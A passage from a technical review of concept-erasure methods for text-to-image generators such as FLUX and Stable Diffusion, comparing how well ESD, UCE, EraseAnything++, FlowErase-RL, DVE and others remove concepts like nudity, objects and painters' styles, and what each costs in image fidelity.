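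Suslik and colleagues built their edits from English Wikipedia and note that changing English tokens wouldn't suppress a concept requested through another language's tokens. An edit to the tokens of "Eiffel" would probably also cover French prompts, but the Chinese and Arabic names for the tower use other tokens. This limit would matter most for multilingual encoders such as Qwen.

### Telling the model to leave a concept out

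Adding an instruction to avoid a subject to every prompt would take less work, and chat models can follow such instructions, but the approach failed in a test on image generators with CLIP encoders. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, the prompts first told the model to forget a concept, such as Vincent van Gogh, and then asked for a picture of it. The pictures still showed him or his style.

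For ten concepts, the researchers generated eight images with each type of prompt and measured how closely they matched the concept. The instruction lowered the average similarity by only 0.0006, and four of the ten concepts showed no decrease. The instruction's words attracted some of the U-Net's cross-attention, but the share going to the concept's tokens hardly fell.

Such a prompt is a hard test because it contradicts itself, so the researchers also tried prompts on SDXL that only asked for an image free of anything associated with Van Gogh or Mickey Mouse. These prompts also pushed the model towards the named concept, so with a CLIP encoder, naming a concept to exclude it has much the same effect as asking for it.

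The conclusion is limited to CLIP-style encoders. A decoder language model handles negation far better, and Qwen-Image's chat template has a natural place for an instruction. An instruction in the template's opening part could change the vectors of the prompt tokens that follow it. Whether the image would change depends on the backbone, which was trained on prompts in the standard template and may not be able to use vectors that mean "a tower, but not that one".

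### Who controls which encoder the generator loads

All of these edits work only if the prompt passes through the edited encoder, but a user who runs FLUX on a private computer can load the original encoder instead. That user can also choose not to run SAFREE or SafeRedir. TEA's threat model covers people who craft prompts, even with full knowledge of the weights, but not people who change the weights.

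Encoder edits therefore suit online services, where the operator chooses the encoder and users supply only text. Lee and colleagues say HiRM is intended for this use. The operator could also update the edit in seconds and apply it to several generators that share an encoder.

For a generator with public weights, a developer might try to make the original encoder useless by training the backbone further with the edited one. This would be difficult if backbones generally tolerate encoder changes as well as Qwen-Image's did in the work of Kou and colleagues, because the retrained backbone would still work with the original encoder.

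## Experiments that erase in the image backbone

Editing the backbone changes the network that generates the concept, so a user can't undo the edit by loading the original text encoder. But the encoder still represents the concept exactly as before, and the edited backbone has to handle every vector the encoder outputs. On FLUX.1, these are the unchanged T5 vectors for each word and CLIP's pooled vector.

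### Moving ESD and related methods to FLUX

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 are flow-matching models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts the noise in a half-formed picture, whereas a flow-matching model predicts a velocity, the direction in which the picture should move. In training, the noisy picture at time $t$ is a mixture of a clean picture $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$,

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

and the backbone learns to predict $x_1-x_0$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and moves against this velocity in small steps. ESD carries over easily, because a model can predict a velocity with and without the prompt just as it can predict noise.

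Fan and colleagues compared EraseAnything++ with older methods they had adapted to FLUX.1-dev and with EraseAnything, the earlier version of their method, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They used each method to erase nudity, ran the 4,703 prompts from real users, and counted the body parts NudeNet detected. The last column totals only the detections of buttocks, female breasts and genitalia.

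| Method | All body parts | Explicit parts only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 200 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 175 |
| EAP | 386 | 133 |
| CA | 344 | 97 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 87 |
| MACE | 256 | 94 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 59 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 40 |
| UCE | 173 | 50 |

ESD-x removed only a sixth of the detections. It trains cross-attention weights, but FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so any FLUX version of ESD-x has to train something else. ESD-u, designed for concepts that appear whatever the prompt says, removed about half.

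UCE has the lowest total number of detections, but armpits, bellies and feet account for 62% of the unedited model's detections. If only explicit parts are counted, EraseAnything++ has fewer detections than UCE, 40 against 50. UCE also damaged ordinary images the most, raising FID from 21.32 to 30.71.

The older methods performed differently in tests on objects. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) erased 12 objects one at a time from FLUX.1-dev, generated 20 images of each, and checked them with a ResNet-50 classifier. The classifier recognised the object in 88.3% of the unedited model's images, compared with 26.3% after erasure with ESD, 28.8% with EraseAnything and 4.2% with CA.

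The averages combine concepts that were erased almost completely with others that were hardly erased at all. ESD left bananas in 95% of images, French horns in 70% and geese in 65%, but it removed every chain saw, garbage truck and parachute. CA left bananas in 10% of images and removed all the French horns and geese. Both methods edited the same backbone with the same T5 vectors as input, so T5 alone can't explain why ESD failed on bananas. A more likely reason is that CA trains the model towards a replacement, while ESD only pushes it away from the concept.

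Moving to FLUX also affected ESD unevenly across objects. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD-u cut the recognition of French horns to 0.4% but left churches at 54.2%. On FLUX, ESD left French horns at 70% and churches at 15%. The FLUX test used 20 images per object, so each image changes the score by five points, and the two tests may have used different variants of ESD. Still, the differences are too large for chance alone.

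### How EraseAnything++ works

EraseAnything++ trains a LoRA, a set of small matrices added to existing weights, for 1,000 steps. It changes only the text-side query and key weights in the FLUX blocks that use separate weights for text and image. The value weights, which determine what a text token contributes when another token attends to it, stay the same, so the edit seems to work mainly by changing which tokens attend to which.

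Training combines an erasure goal with a preservation goal. Erasure uses two losses and a change to the prompts:

1. The velocity loss is ESD's, with velocities in place of noise predictions and a strength of $\eta=2$.

2. An attention penalty adds up the attention that all positions pay to the concept's own tokens. Making it smaller trains the model to ignore those tokens.
3. During training, the word order of each prompt changes at random, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore a fixed position. Fan and colleagues consider this safe because they believe that T5 and the backbone tolerate reordered words.

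Preservation also has two parts. For prompts about other things, the model's velocities must stay close to the original ones. A contrastive loss then works on the attention features of the concept's word, $F^e$, which Fan and colleagues extract early in generation. They replace the word in the prompt with a synonym, which gives features $F^{\text{syn}}$, and with three unrelated concepts, which give features $F^{k_i}$. The aim is to move the concept's features away from the synonym's and towards those of the unrelated concepts. A loss that does this when training minimises it is

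$$L_{\text{rsc}}=\log\frac{\exp(F^e\cdot F^{\text{syn}}/0.07)}{\sum_i\exp(F^e\cdot F^{k_i}/0.07)}$$

Fan and colleagues print this fraction upside down. Minimising it as printed would pull the concept towards its synonym, the opposite of what they describe, so either the printed formula contains an error or the code maximises it.

The synonyms come from the word lists in NLTK, a standard language-processing toolkit. GPT-4o chooses the unrelated concepts, because similarity between T5's vectors for single words had proved unreliable for this.

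A weight $\lambda$ balances the two goals, and it changes as training proceeds:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\!\Big(0,\;\lambda-\beta\Big[\frac{L_p^{\text{before}}-L_p^{\text{after}}}{\alpha}+\varepsilon\Big]\Big)$$

$L_p$ is the preservation loss, measured before and after a training step, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\beta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ reacts. If a step raises the preservation loss by more than $\alpha\varepsilon$, the bracket becomes negative and $\lambda$ grows, so later steps protect other content more. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ therefore sets how much damage to other content the method allows in order to erase the concept. With no tolerance, 236 body parts remained in the nudity test. The default of 0.05 left 182, and 0.20 left 160.

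#### Synonyms

Fan and colleagues also erased ten things (such as soccer), ten abstract concepts (such as art styles) and ten relationships (such as a kiss). They scored images for prompts that used the concept's name and for prompts that used a synonym. The table gives the scores for things and relationships, where lower scores mean better erasure.

| Method | Things, named | Things, synonym | Relationships, named | Relationships, synonym |
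|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 14.8 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| ESD-x | 14.5 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| UCE | 12.4 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 23.8 |
| MACE | 13.8 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| EraseAnything++ | 12.4 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 19.1 |

Without scores for the unedited model, it's hard to say how much of each concept survived. Unrelated concepts, which the edit was supposed to keep, scored 26.9 after EraseAnything++, so a synonym score of 27.5 after UCE suggests little or no erasure. No method blocked the names better than UCE, but it was among the worst at blocking synonyms, much as in the Mario test on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

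EraseAnything++ did better, but its synonym score for things was still 50% higher than its score for names. MACE came close to EraseAnything++ without the contrastive loss, so that loss isn't the only way to extend erasure to synonyms.

When Fan and colleagues left out the word-list synonyms, the count in the nudity test rose from 182 to 251. When they left out the unrelated concepts, the count was almost unchanged at 181, but ordinary images got worse. Drawing the unrelated concepts at random from T5's vocabulary gave a count of 191. The synonyms therefore help to erase, while the language model's choices of unrelated concepts mainly protect other content.

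In a test on 100 celebrities, half of whom were to be erased, the velocity loss contributed little. The full method scored 20.1 on the erased people, where lower is better, and 21.8 without the velocity loss. The velocity loss with only the basic preservation loss scored 26.8, close to the 28.8 for the people it was meant to keep. This suggests that an adapted ESD loss does little on FLUX once another loss holds the rest of the model in place.

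#### Painters and automated attacks

The older methods erased painters' styles but also damaged styles they should have kept. In a test with 100 painters to erase and 100 to keep, images matched the erased styles with almost the same score after ESD-x (20.89) as after EraseAnything++ (20.71). But the styles to be kept scored only 21.21 after ESD-x, against 27.32 after EraseAnything++. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x had left other painters' styles nearly intact. Erasing 100 painters is harder than erasing one, so the change of generator may not explain the greater damage.

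Fan and colleagues write that automated attacks succeeded least often against their method, EraseAnything++, on every benchmark. Their table supports this for only one of the four prompt sets. On the shorter Ring-A-Bell set, attacks succeeded 22.93% of the time against EraseAnything++ and 11.01% against ESD-x. An attack designed for flow-matching models succeeded at least 85% of the time against every method in the comparison.

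### Why blocking attention to a token is fragile

The attention penalty grew out of a simpler experiment. In FLUX, every row of the attention matrix shows how one position divides its attention among all the tokens, so a token's influence on the others runs through its column. Fan and colleagues located the tokens of a concept's name and set their columns to zero:

$$W_{\text{attn}}[:,:,\text{idx}]=0$$

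In simple prompts this erased the concept, but a slight misspelling of "soccer" or of a brand name was enough to bring it back.

Suppose a rule blocks the tokens of "Eiffel". The tokenizer splits a misspelled "Eiffel" into different tokens, perhaps more of them, so the rule finds no match or blocks a neighbouring token. T5 then encodes the tokens together. Because T5 was trained on web text, which contains many misspellings, the resulting vectors probably still resemble those of the correct word, and the backbone draws the tower.

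This weakness comes from identifying a concept by its tokens. T5 may make it worse because it handles misspellings well, but the same rule would also fail on a CLIP model whenever CLIP encoded the misspelled word with its intended meaning. Paraphrases are harder still, since a phrase like "the iron tower built for the 1889 exhibition in Paris" contains no piece of "Eiffel" and so leaves no column to block.

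Training with the attention penalty is less brittle than setting columns to zero. The new weights apply to every text vector, so they also affect a misspelling or synonym whose vector resembles the name's. Shuffling the words helps protect against the name appearing in a new position, but only the synonyms introduce new words, and they are single words from a list. Fan and colleagues report no tests with descriptions, facts or translations.

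Their nudity test does cover requests that avoid the concept's name, because many of the users' prompts never mention nudity. But such prompts rarely produce nudity even without erasure. Zhang and colleagues found it in only 8.1% of the images that the unedited FLUX.1-dev generated from the same set. The test also provides little evidence about landmarks or characters, which a user can identify by a fact instead of a name.

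### Rewarding images without the concept

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) avoids tokens by judging the finished picture. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its output instead of on correct answers. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images. Image $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the training signal is how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

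$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. An update then makes the better-than-average images more likely.

For nudity, the reward combines a detector's scores with a CLIP score:

$$r=\text{neutral}-2\cdot\text{sensitive}+\text{CLIP}(x,c^{\top})$$

Here $x$ is the image and $c^{\top}$ is a version of the prompt without the concept. Without the CLIP term, an image that the detector rates 0.9 neutral and 0.1 sensitive gets a reward of 0.7, and one with the opposite ratings gets −1.7. There is no detector for objects and painters, and the reward is the CLIP term alone.

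Some batches instead contain prompts unrelated to the concept being erased, with a reward for images that match the prompt and stay close to stored reference images. The share of these batches rises when erasure is going well and falls when it isn't.

The experiments used FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX.1. On the users' prompts, the number of detected body parts fell from 602 to 53, although detections of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11. For ten objects, the classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell to an average of 0.77% of its original value, compared with 5.5% when the method erased ten objects at once.

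The object and painter experiments don't test indirect prompts. The training prompts name the object in a simple scene, such as "a church near a tree", and the test prompts ask for "an image of" the object by name.

In principle, the method could train on indirect prompts, such as one about the tower on the Champ de Mars, because the reward doesn't depend on how the request is worded. But if $c^{\top}$ were "a tower in a park", a picture of the Eiffel Tower would match it well and earn a high reward. Erasing a landmark this way would therefore need a detector for that landmark, as the nudity version has for nudity.

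Relative rewards also need variation within the group. If all the images in a group show the tower, the differences between their rewards reflect lighting or composition and don't guide training towards removing the tower. This may be why the method failed to erase gas pumps when it used only the erasure reward, leaving 88.8% of the original accuracy. Adding the batches of unrelated prompts reduced this to 0%. It isn't clear why rewards for unrelated prompts should affect erasure so much, and the comparison covers only gas pumps.

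### Correcting the velocity during generation

Zhang and colleagues leave all weights alone. Their method, Differential Vector Erasure (DVE), changes the backbone's predictions while it generates. At each step, the backbone predicts a velocity for the user's prompt, one for the erased concept and one for an anchor, such as "tower" for "Eiffel Tower". With velocities measured from noise towards the picture, the difference

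$$\Delta v=v_{\text{anchor}}-v_{\text{erased}}$$

points away from the concept and towards its replacement. The method then measures how far the user's velocity points along this direction:

$$s=\frac{v_{\text{user}}\cdot\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert}$$

A strongly negative $s$ means that the picture is heading for the erased concept. If $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the method adds a correction:

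$$v'=v_{\text{user}}+\gamma\,(\tau-s)\,\frac{\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma=3$ and $\tau=-15$. If $s=-40$, the correction has length $3\times(40-15)=75$ and the new velocity has a projection of $+35$, so the picture moves towards the anchor. If $s=-10$, which is above $\tau$, nothing changes. Without the threshold rule, only 22 body parts remained in the nudity test, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 30.87 to 24.83. With the rule, 146 remained and the score was 30.04.

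This approach should suit indirect prompts because it compares the backbone's velocities. If the backbone draws the Eiffel Tower for "the tower on the Champ de Mars", its velocity should resemble the one for "Eiffel Tower", even if T5 gives the two prompts very different vectors. T5 has to represent only the two reference prompts correctly.

The method may be weak in the first steps, when the picture is almost pure noise and the velocity points towards an average of everything the prompt might produce. If a description produces the tower only some of the time, $s$ may not cross the threshold until the tower has begun to form. Late corrections still help to some extent, since limiting corrections to the first 8 of 28 steps left 212 body parts instead of 146.

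The published tests don't settle whether DVE works on such prompts, because the object and style tests use prompts that name the concept. The evidence on prompts that don't name it again comes from nudity tests.

The choice of anchor also affects how well erasure works. Zhang and colleagues usually chose the broader category. When they had a chat model choose instead, the average recognition rate for erased objects rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. The rate for French horns rose from 5% with "instrument" as the anchor to 25% with "brass instrument", probably because a closer anchor gives a shorter and less reliable difference to work with. The chat model's instructions recommend "tower" as an anchor for the Eiffel Tower but warn against "pet" for "dog", since a picture of a pet is likely to show a dog. "Tower" could have the same problem if the image model's typical tower looks like the Eiffel Tower.

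The two extra predictions triple the generation time, from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds per image. Like SAFREE, DVE works only if the operator runs it.

### Pruning, and disagreements between papers

*Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) describes a method that compares the distributions of finished images and learns which of the backbone's neurons to mask. Like the reward in FlowErase-RL, its objective depends on the final image, so it doesn't need to locate a token. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the users' prompts, it left 362 body parts, more than MACE or UCE did. That comparison covers only nudity, so it doesn't show how pruning would handle a description of a landmark.

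EraseAnything and DVE are now standard baselines, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), a later method for erasing several concepts at once, describes both. The results for EraseAnything and DVE depend heavily on who runs the test. The table gives the percentage of the unedited model's detections that remained after erasure. The FLUX.1-dev figures come from Fan and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues, and the FLUX.1-schnell figures from *FlowErase-RL*.

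| Method | Nudity, dev | Nudity, schnell | Objects, dev | Objects, schnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 84 | 70 | 30 | 55 |
| CA | 57 | – | 5 | – |
| EraseAnything | 33 | 60 | 33 | 79 |
| Minimalist Concept Erasure | 60 | – | – | – |
| DVE | 24 | 33 | 4 | 4 |
| FlowErase-RL | – | 9 | – | 1 |

EraseAnything left a third of the detections in its own developers' tests and 60% in a test by a rival method's developers on a different version of FLUX. ESD-x left 84% and ESD-u left 52%, so comparisons that quote only the 84% figure make ESD look weaker than it is.

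DVE scores 4% for objects in both columns, but the two tests differ in how well it preserved other objects. Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier still recognised other objects in 86.3% of images, compared with 88.3% before the edit. In the FlowErase-RL paper, other objects kept only 19.4% of their original accuracy under DVE, so the method may have erased its target there by damaging objects in general. The threshold could be responsible, because the score $s$ is a length that changes with the size of the image and the scale of the model's velocities. A threshold of −15 that leaves harmless prompts uncorrected on one model may trigger corrections for them on another.

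The style results on FLUX are not very informative. Zhang and colleagues tested three painters with a style classifier and 50 prompts each. For the unedited FLUX.1-dev, the classifier's top prediction was never the right painter, and Van Gogh was among its top five predictions in only 22% of images. Either FLUX.1-dev imitates these painters poorly or the classifier doesn't recognise its imitations. In both cases, there was almost no detectable style for an erasure method to remove.

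### Is T5 or joint attention responsible?

FLUX differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in its encoder, its attention, its training objective and its size. Fan and colleagues name both T5 and the missing cross-attention layers as obstacles, but they don't vary one while holding the other fixed.

Some of the difficulties clearly come from the backbone alone or the encoder alone. Joint attention leaves ESD-x without the weights it was designed to train, and would do so with a CLIP encoder too. T5's single-word vectors give poor neighbours, and its large output takes a lot of work to search. Both of these problems would also arise with cross-attention.

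Zhang and colleagues moved two methods that work during generation to FLUX.1-dev. GLoCE, which adjusts activations inside the U-Net, left 512 of the 605 body parts, and SAFREE, which edits the text vectors, left 440. They attribute GLoCE's failure to the new backbone and SAFREE's to its reliance on CLIP's representation of meaning. The explanation for SAFREE is doubtful, because Farashah and colleagues found it just as weak on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which doesn't use T5.

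FlowErase-RL tests one method on both kinds of generator. It left 4% of the detected body parts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (29 of 743) and 9% on FLUX.1-schnell. The small gap suggests that neither T5 nor joint attention prevents erasure when the objective depends on the image. But the edit did much more damage to Stable Diffusion 1.4, where FID rose from 34.86 to 56.38, so part of the gap may reflect a stronger edit. DVE also worked with unchanged settings on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, leaving 77 of 277 body parts. This shows that it transfers between generators, but both generators combine T5 with joint attention.

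T5 alone doesn't make closed-form edits impossible, although blaming it seemed most justified for these edits after LocoEdit produced meaningless images on DeepFloyd. UCE solves for new weights in FLUX, which also uses T5. It removed 71% of the detected body parts, and it removed the names of things as well as any other method. The images got noticeably worse but still matched ordinary captions to a fair degree, with a CLIP score of 24.56 against 30.87. The two results don't contradict each other, because FLUX also takes a pooled vector from CLIP and DeepFloyd takes nothing from CLIP.

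Separating the effect of the text encoder from that of the attention requires generators that differ in only one of the two, and none of the generators in these experiments pairs joint attention with CLIP alone. The four models in *Mamoda2.5* have the right design because they combine each of two encoders with each of two ways of feeding in the text. If the same edit leaked more with one encoder under both kinds of attention, the encoder would be responsible, whereas if it leaked more under joint attention with both encoders, the attention would be responsible. The test would need prompts that describe the erased concept as well as prompts that name it, since the encoders are most likely to differ on descriptions.

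Fan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *FlowErase-RL* don't test any generator that uses a decoder LLM as its text encoder. Most such generators also use joint attention, so the lack of cross-attention layers is still an obstacle, but the problems with T5's single-word vectors may not apply. In Qwen-Image, if a method penalized attention to the tokens of "Eiffel Tower", the concept could still reach the image through the template tokens. DVE and FlowErase-RL don't depend on which tokens carry the concept, so they are easier to try there.

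## What each choice costs in prompt fidelity

An edit that stops a generator from drawing the Eiffel Tower changes weights or vectors that other prompts also use. Researchers usually measure the damage on captions from MS-COCO, using FID for image quality and CLIP score for the match between image and caption. Some also check how often a classifier still recognises concepts the edit should have left alone.

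The table below collects these figures. The Stable Diffusion rows come from Farashah and colleagues, the FLUX.1-dev rows from Fan and colleagues, and the FLUX.1-schnell rows from *FlowErase-RL*. "Kept" is the classifier's accuracy on objects other than the erased one, as a percentage of its accuracy before the edit. Only rows with the same generator and erased concept are comparable.

| Generator and erased concept | Method | What it changes | FID | CLIP score | Kept (%) |
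|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity | None | – | – | 31.45 | – |
| | TEA | Encoder | 13.96 | 30.72 | – |
| | DES | Encoder | 14.08 | 30.48 | – |
| | AdvUnlearn | Encoder | 14.37 | 29.17 | – |
| | GLoCE | Backbone | 13.98 | 30.16 | – |
| | SalUn | Backbone | 36.44 | 28.80 | – |
| | ESD | Backbone | 11.96 | 30.55 | – |
| | UCE | Backbone | 11.75 | 31.28 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, nudity | None | – | – | 32.25 | – |
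| | TEA | Encoder | 11.03 | 31.13 | – |
| | DES | Encoder | 8.87 | 32.12 | – |
| | SAFREE | Text vectors at run time | 9.80 | 31.88 | – |
| FLUX.1-dev, nudity | None | – | 21.32 | 30.87 | – |
| | EraseAnything++ | Backbone | 21.67 | 30.35 | – |
| | MACE | Backbone | 24.15 | 29.52 | – |
| | ESD-u | Backbone | 22.48 | 28.07 | – |
| | UCE | Backbone | 30.71 | 24.56 | – |
| FLUX.1-schnell, nudity | None | – | 21.98 | 31.33 | – |
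| | ESD | Backbone | 21.60 | 31.06 | – |
| | FlowErase-RL | Backbone | 21.27 | 32.57 | – |
| FLUX.1-schnell, one object | None | – | 43.55 | 31.22 | 100 |
| | ESD | Backbone | 46.66 | 30.80 | 55.4 |
| | EraseAnything | Backbone | 43.14 | 30.84 | 71.7 |
| | DVE | Backbone predictions at run time | 23.68 | 30.28 | 19.4 |
| | FlowErase-RL | Backbone | 46.09 | 31.58 | 98.1 |

FID depends heavily on how it is measured. TEA's edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 13.96 on 5,000 captions and 46.50 on 1,000, because small samples raise FID. The reference images also seem to differ between papers. Farashah and colleagues give no FID for the unedited model, and their lowest value, 5.52, is for SPM, after which 83% of attacks still succeeded, so they were probably measuring distance from the original model's own images. If so, FID in the Stable Diffusion rows shows how much the images changed, whereas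 in the FLUX rows it shows how far the images are from real photographs.

### Encoder and backbone edits of equal strength

The Stable Diffusion 1.4 rows give the fairest comparison between the two places to erase, because Farashah and colleagues tested every method under the same conditions. The loss in fidelity should be weighed against the strength of the erasure, since UCE lost only 0.17 points of CLIP score but left 43% of attacks successful.

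Five methods brought the average attack success rate below 5%. The encoder edits TEA, DES and AdvUnlearn lost 0.73, 0.97 and 2.28 points of CLIP score, and the backbone methods GLoCE and SalUn lost 1.29 and 2.65. FID was almost the same for all of them except SalUn. TEA lost the least CLIP score, but the encoder and backbone ranges overlap, so on this evidence prompt fidelity depends more on the method than on which network it changes.

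On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA lost 1.12 points and DES lost only 0.13. TEA also had a worse FID, at 11.03 against 8.87. But about three times as many attacks succeeded against DES as against TEA, so the difference partly reflects DES's weaker edit. On version 1.4, where the two methods erased about equally well, TEA lost less.

The version 3.5 group contains no backbone edit, so we can't use it to tell whether editing the encoders of a T5 generator reduces prompt fidelity more than editing its backbone. FLUX would allow that comparison, but Farashah and colleagues report no FID or CLIP score for the edited encoders they transferred to it.

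Among backbone edits on FLUX.1-dev, EraseAnything++ lowered the CLIP score least, by 0.52 points, and UCE lowered it most, by 6.31. UCE's drop is surprising because it lost only 0.17 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its formula may fit joint attention less well, but the two tests also differ in other ways, including how many concepts the researchers chose to protect.

### Trading erasure for fidelity in the encoder

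TEA's preservation weight sets how strongly training holds the anchor prompts' vectors in place, so varying it shows the trade-off. Farashah and colleagues varied it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using 1,000 captions, for which the unedited model's CLIP score was 31.51.

| Preservation weight | Adversarial weight | Attack success rate (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 52.65 | 30.01 |
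| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 48.13 | 30.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.12 | 46.41 | 30.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 46.50 | 30.65 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.87 | 45.24 | 30.70 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.96 | 42.63 | 30.97 |

Moving from the gentlest setting to the default (1.0 and 0.5) cut the attack success rate by 3.8 percentage points and lowered the CLIP score by 0.32 points. Moving from the default to the strongest setting cut the attack success rate by only another 0.7 percentage points and lowered the CLIP score by another 0.64. Blocking the last few successful attacks therefore reduces the CLIP score the most. Even the gentlest setting scored 0.54 points lower than the unedited model.

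The sweep also helps show whether aligning every token in TEA is useful in itself or just makes the edit stronger. The version that aligned only the concept's own tokens had an FID of 42.89, a CLIP score of 30.88 and an attack success rate of 11.8%. The gentlest version that aligned every token did about the same damage to ordinary images, but its attack success rate was only 5.0%. Aligning every token therefore erased more for similar damage, at least in CLIP.

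#### Long and compositional prompts

An encoder edit changes the vectors that every later stage uses, so an error in one word's vector affects every prompt that contains the word in a similar context. TEA uses anchor prompts to try to prevent such errors, but these are short captions, mostly of one person in one setting. The published examples contain no counts and rarely relate one object to another. Whether the edited encoder still handles a prompt like "three red boats behind a stone bridge" depends on how well the preservation extends to prompts unlike those captions.

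Such errors are more likely in long prompts. For illustration, suppose the edit has an independent 1% chance of changing each word enough for the backbone to process it incorrectly. A 10-word prompt would then have no such errors 90% of the time, but a 100-word prompt only 37% of the time.

The damage could be smaller if backbones determine counts and relations themselves, as experiments by Spingarn and colleagues suggest. But those experiments used averages of the original encoder's vectors, and an edited encoder may shift the vectors in other directions.

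#### Painters and celebrities

Encoder edits also damage concepts related to the erased one. After TEA erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 3.5, pictures in that style differed from the original model's by an LPIPS distance of 0.46, and pictures in other painters' styles differed by 0.26. The run-time method SAFREE did worse, changing pictures in the other painters' styles (0.49) more than those in Van Gogh's (0.41).

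On Stable Diffusion 1.4, two backbone methods, UCE and GLoCE, barely changed other painters' images. UCE changed Van Gogh images by 0.25 and other painters' images by 0.05, compared with 0.40 and 0.18 for TEA. UCE and GLoCE also changed Van Gogh images less than TEA did, so some of their selectivity may reflect a weaker edit. ESD, which also edits the backbone, was less selective than TEA, at 0.40 and 0.26.

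The more celebrities TEA erased, the worse the model became at generating others. A classifier recognised the intended person in 89.8% of the original model's images of 100 other celebrities, in 89.7% after TEA erased one person and in 82.6% after it erased ten. GLoCE stayed close to the original even with ten erased. It adds a separate module to the backbone for each erased person, and the module acts only on image features that activate it.

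### What a backbone edit damages

A backbone edit does not change the text vectors, but the weights that draw the erased concept also help draw things that look like it. Erasing the Eiffel Tower might damage pictures of Tokyo Tower, electricity pylons and iron bridges, even though their names have little in common with "Eiffel". Prompts about people in a park could be unaffected.

In tests, erasing a concept often also damages a model's ability to generate things that don't resemble it. The FLUX.1-schnell test used ten dissimilar objects, including a church, a fish, a chain saw and a parachute. After ESD erased one of them, the classifier's accuracy on the other nine fell to 55.4% of its original value.

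Fan and colleagues erased the styles of 100 painters from FLUX.1-dev and aimed to keep those of 100 others. After erasure with ESD-u, the images matched the erased styles with a score of 19.66 and the kept styles with 19.55, so the edit weakened both about equally. When they erased everyday things, images of unrelated concepts scored 19.6 after UCE and 26.9 after EraseAnything++.

Erasing several concepts in one generator makes the damage worse. *FlowErase-RL* reports these results for its own method on FLUX.1-schnell:

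| Objects erased | Kept (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 43.55 | 31.22 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 38.85 | 31.93 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 45.63 | 30.94 |
| 5 | 71.3 | 50.50 | 30.34 |
| 10 | – | 75.07 | 30.26 |

The row for one object makes the start of the trend look steeper than it is, because its figures match those for the garbage truck, which had the lowest FID of the ten objects. The average FID for erasing a single object was 46.09. Compared with that average, erasing three objects did little more damage, and clear damage began at five.

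The size of the loss also depends on the generator. Erasing nudity with the same method lowered the CLIP score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 33.11 to 28.35 but raised that of FLUX.1-schnell. *FlowErase-RL* suggests that Stable Diffusion 1.4, the smaller model, is easier to disturb. If so, some measurements on it may overstate the loss in newer generators.

### Neighbouring concepts in EraseBench

The concepts closest to the erased one are most at risk, but MS-COCO captions rarely mention them. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, to test them. A language model helped choose the concepts, and people then checked them and removed those that generators couldn't draw well.

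The concepts are related in four ways. Some look alike, such as a cat and a tiger, and some are painters with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne. Others are closely related members of a broader category, such as a goldfish and a guppy, or things that people mention together, such as a lock and a key. Amara and colleagues erased one concept, wrote more than ten prompts, from simple to elaborate, for each of its related concepts, and generated ten images per prompt.

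Five methods were tested, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a single CLIP encoder. AdvUnlearn edits that encoder, and the other four edit the backbone. The table gives the percentage of images in which a CLIP model recognised the concept the prompt asked for.

| Method | Erased objects | Objects that look similar | Painters with similar styles | Things mentioned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
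| None | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

For members of the same category, recognition fell from 92.1% to 66.9% after MACE, 60.1% after AdvUnlearn and 36.7% after Receler.

The encoder edit was not clearly better or worse than the backbone edits. AdvUnlearn and Receler erased objects almost equally well and did almost equal damage to similar-looking objects. UCE kept the most neighbours, but the CLIP model still recognised the erased object in 41.8% of UCE's images. Of the three kinds of neighbour in the table, painters lost the most under every method. Erasing Van Gogh also removed the style of Cézanne, which suggests that these edits remove something broader than one painter.

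#### Scoring by questions and answers

Amara and colleagues also scored 6,246 pairs of prompts and images with Gecko, in which a language model writes questions about the prompt's contents and a vision-language model answers them from the image. The score is the percentage of correct answers. In one example, a model with "cat" erased drew the rocks, mountains and sky in the prompt but not the tiger, and the omission showed up in the answers.

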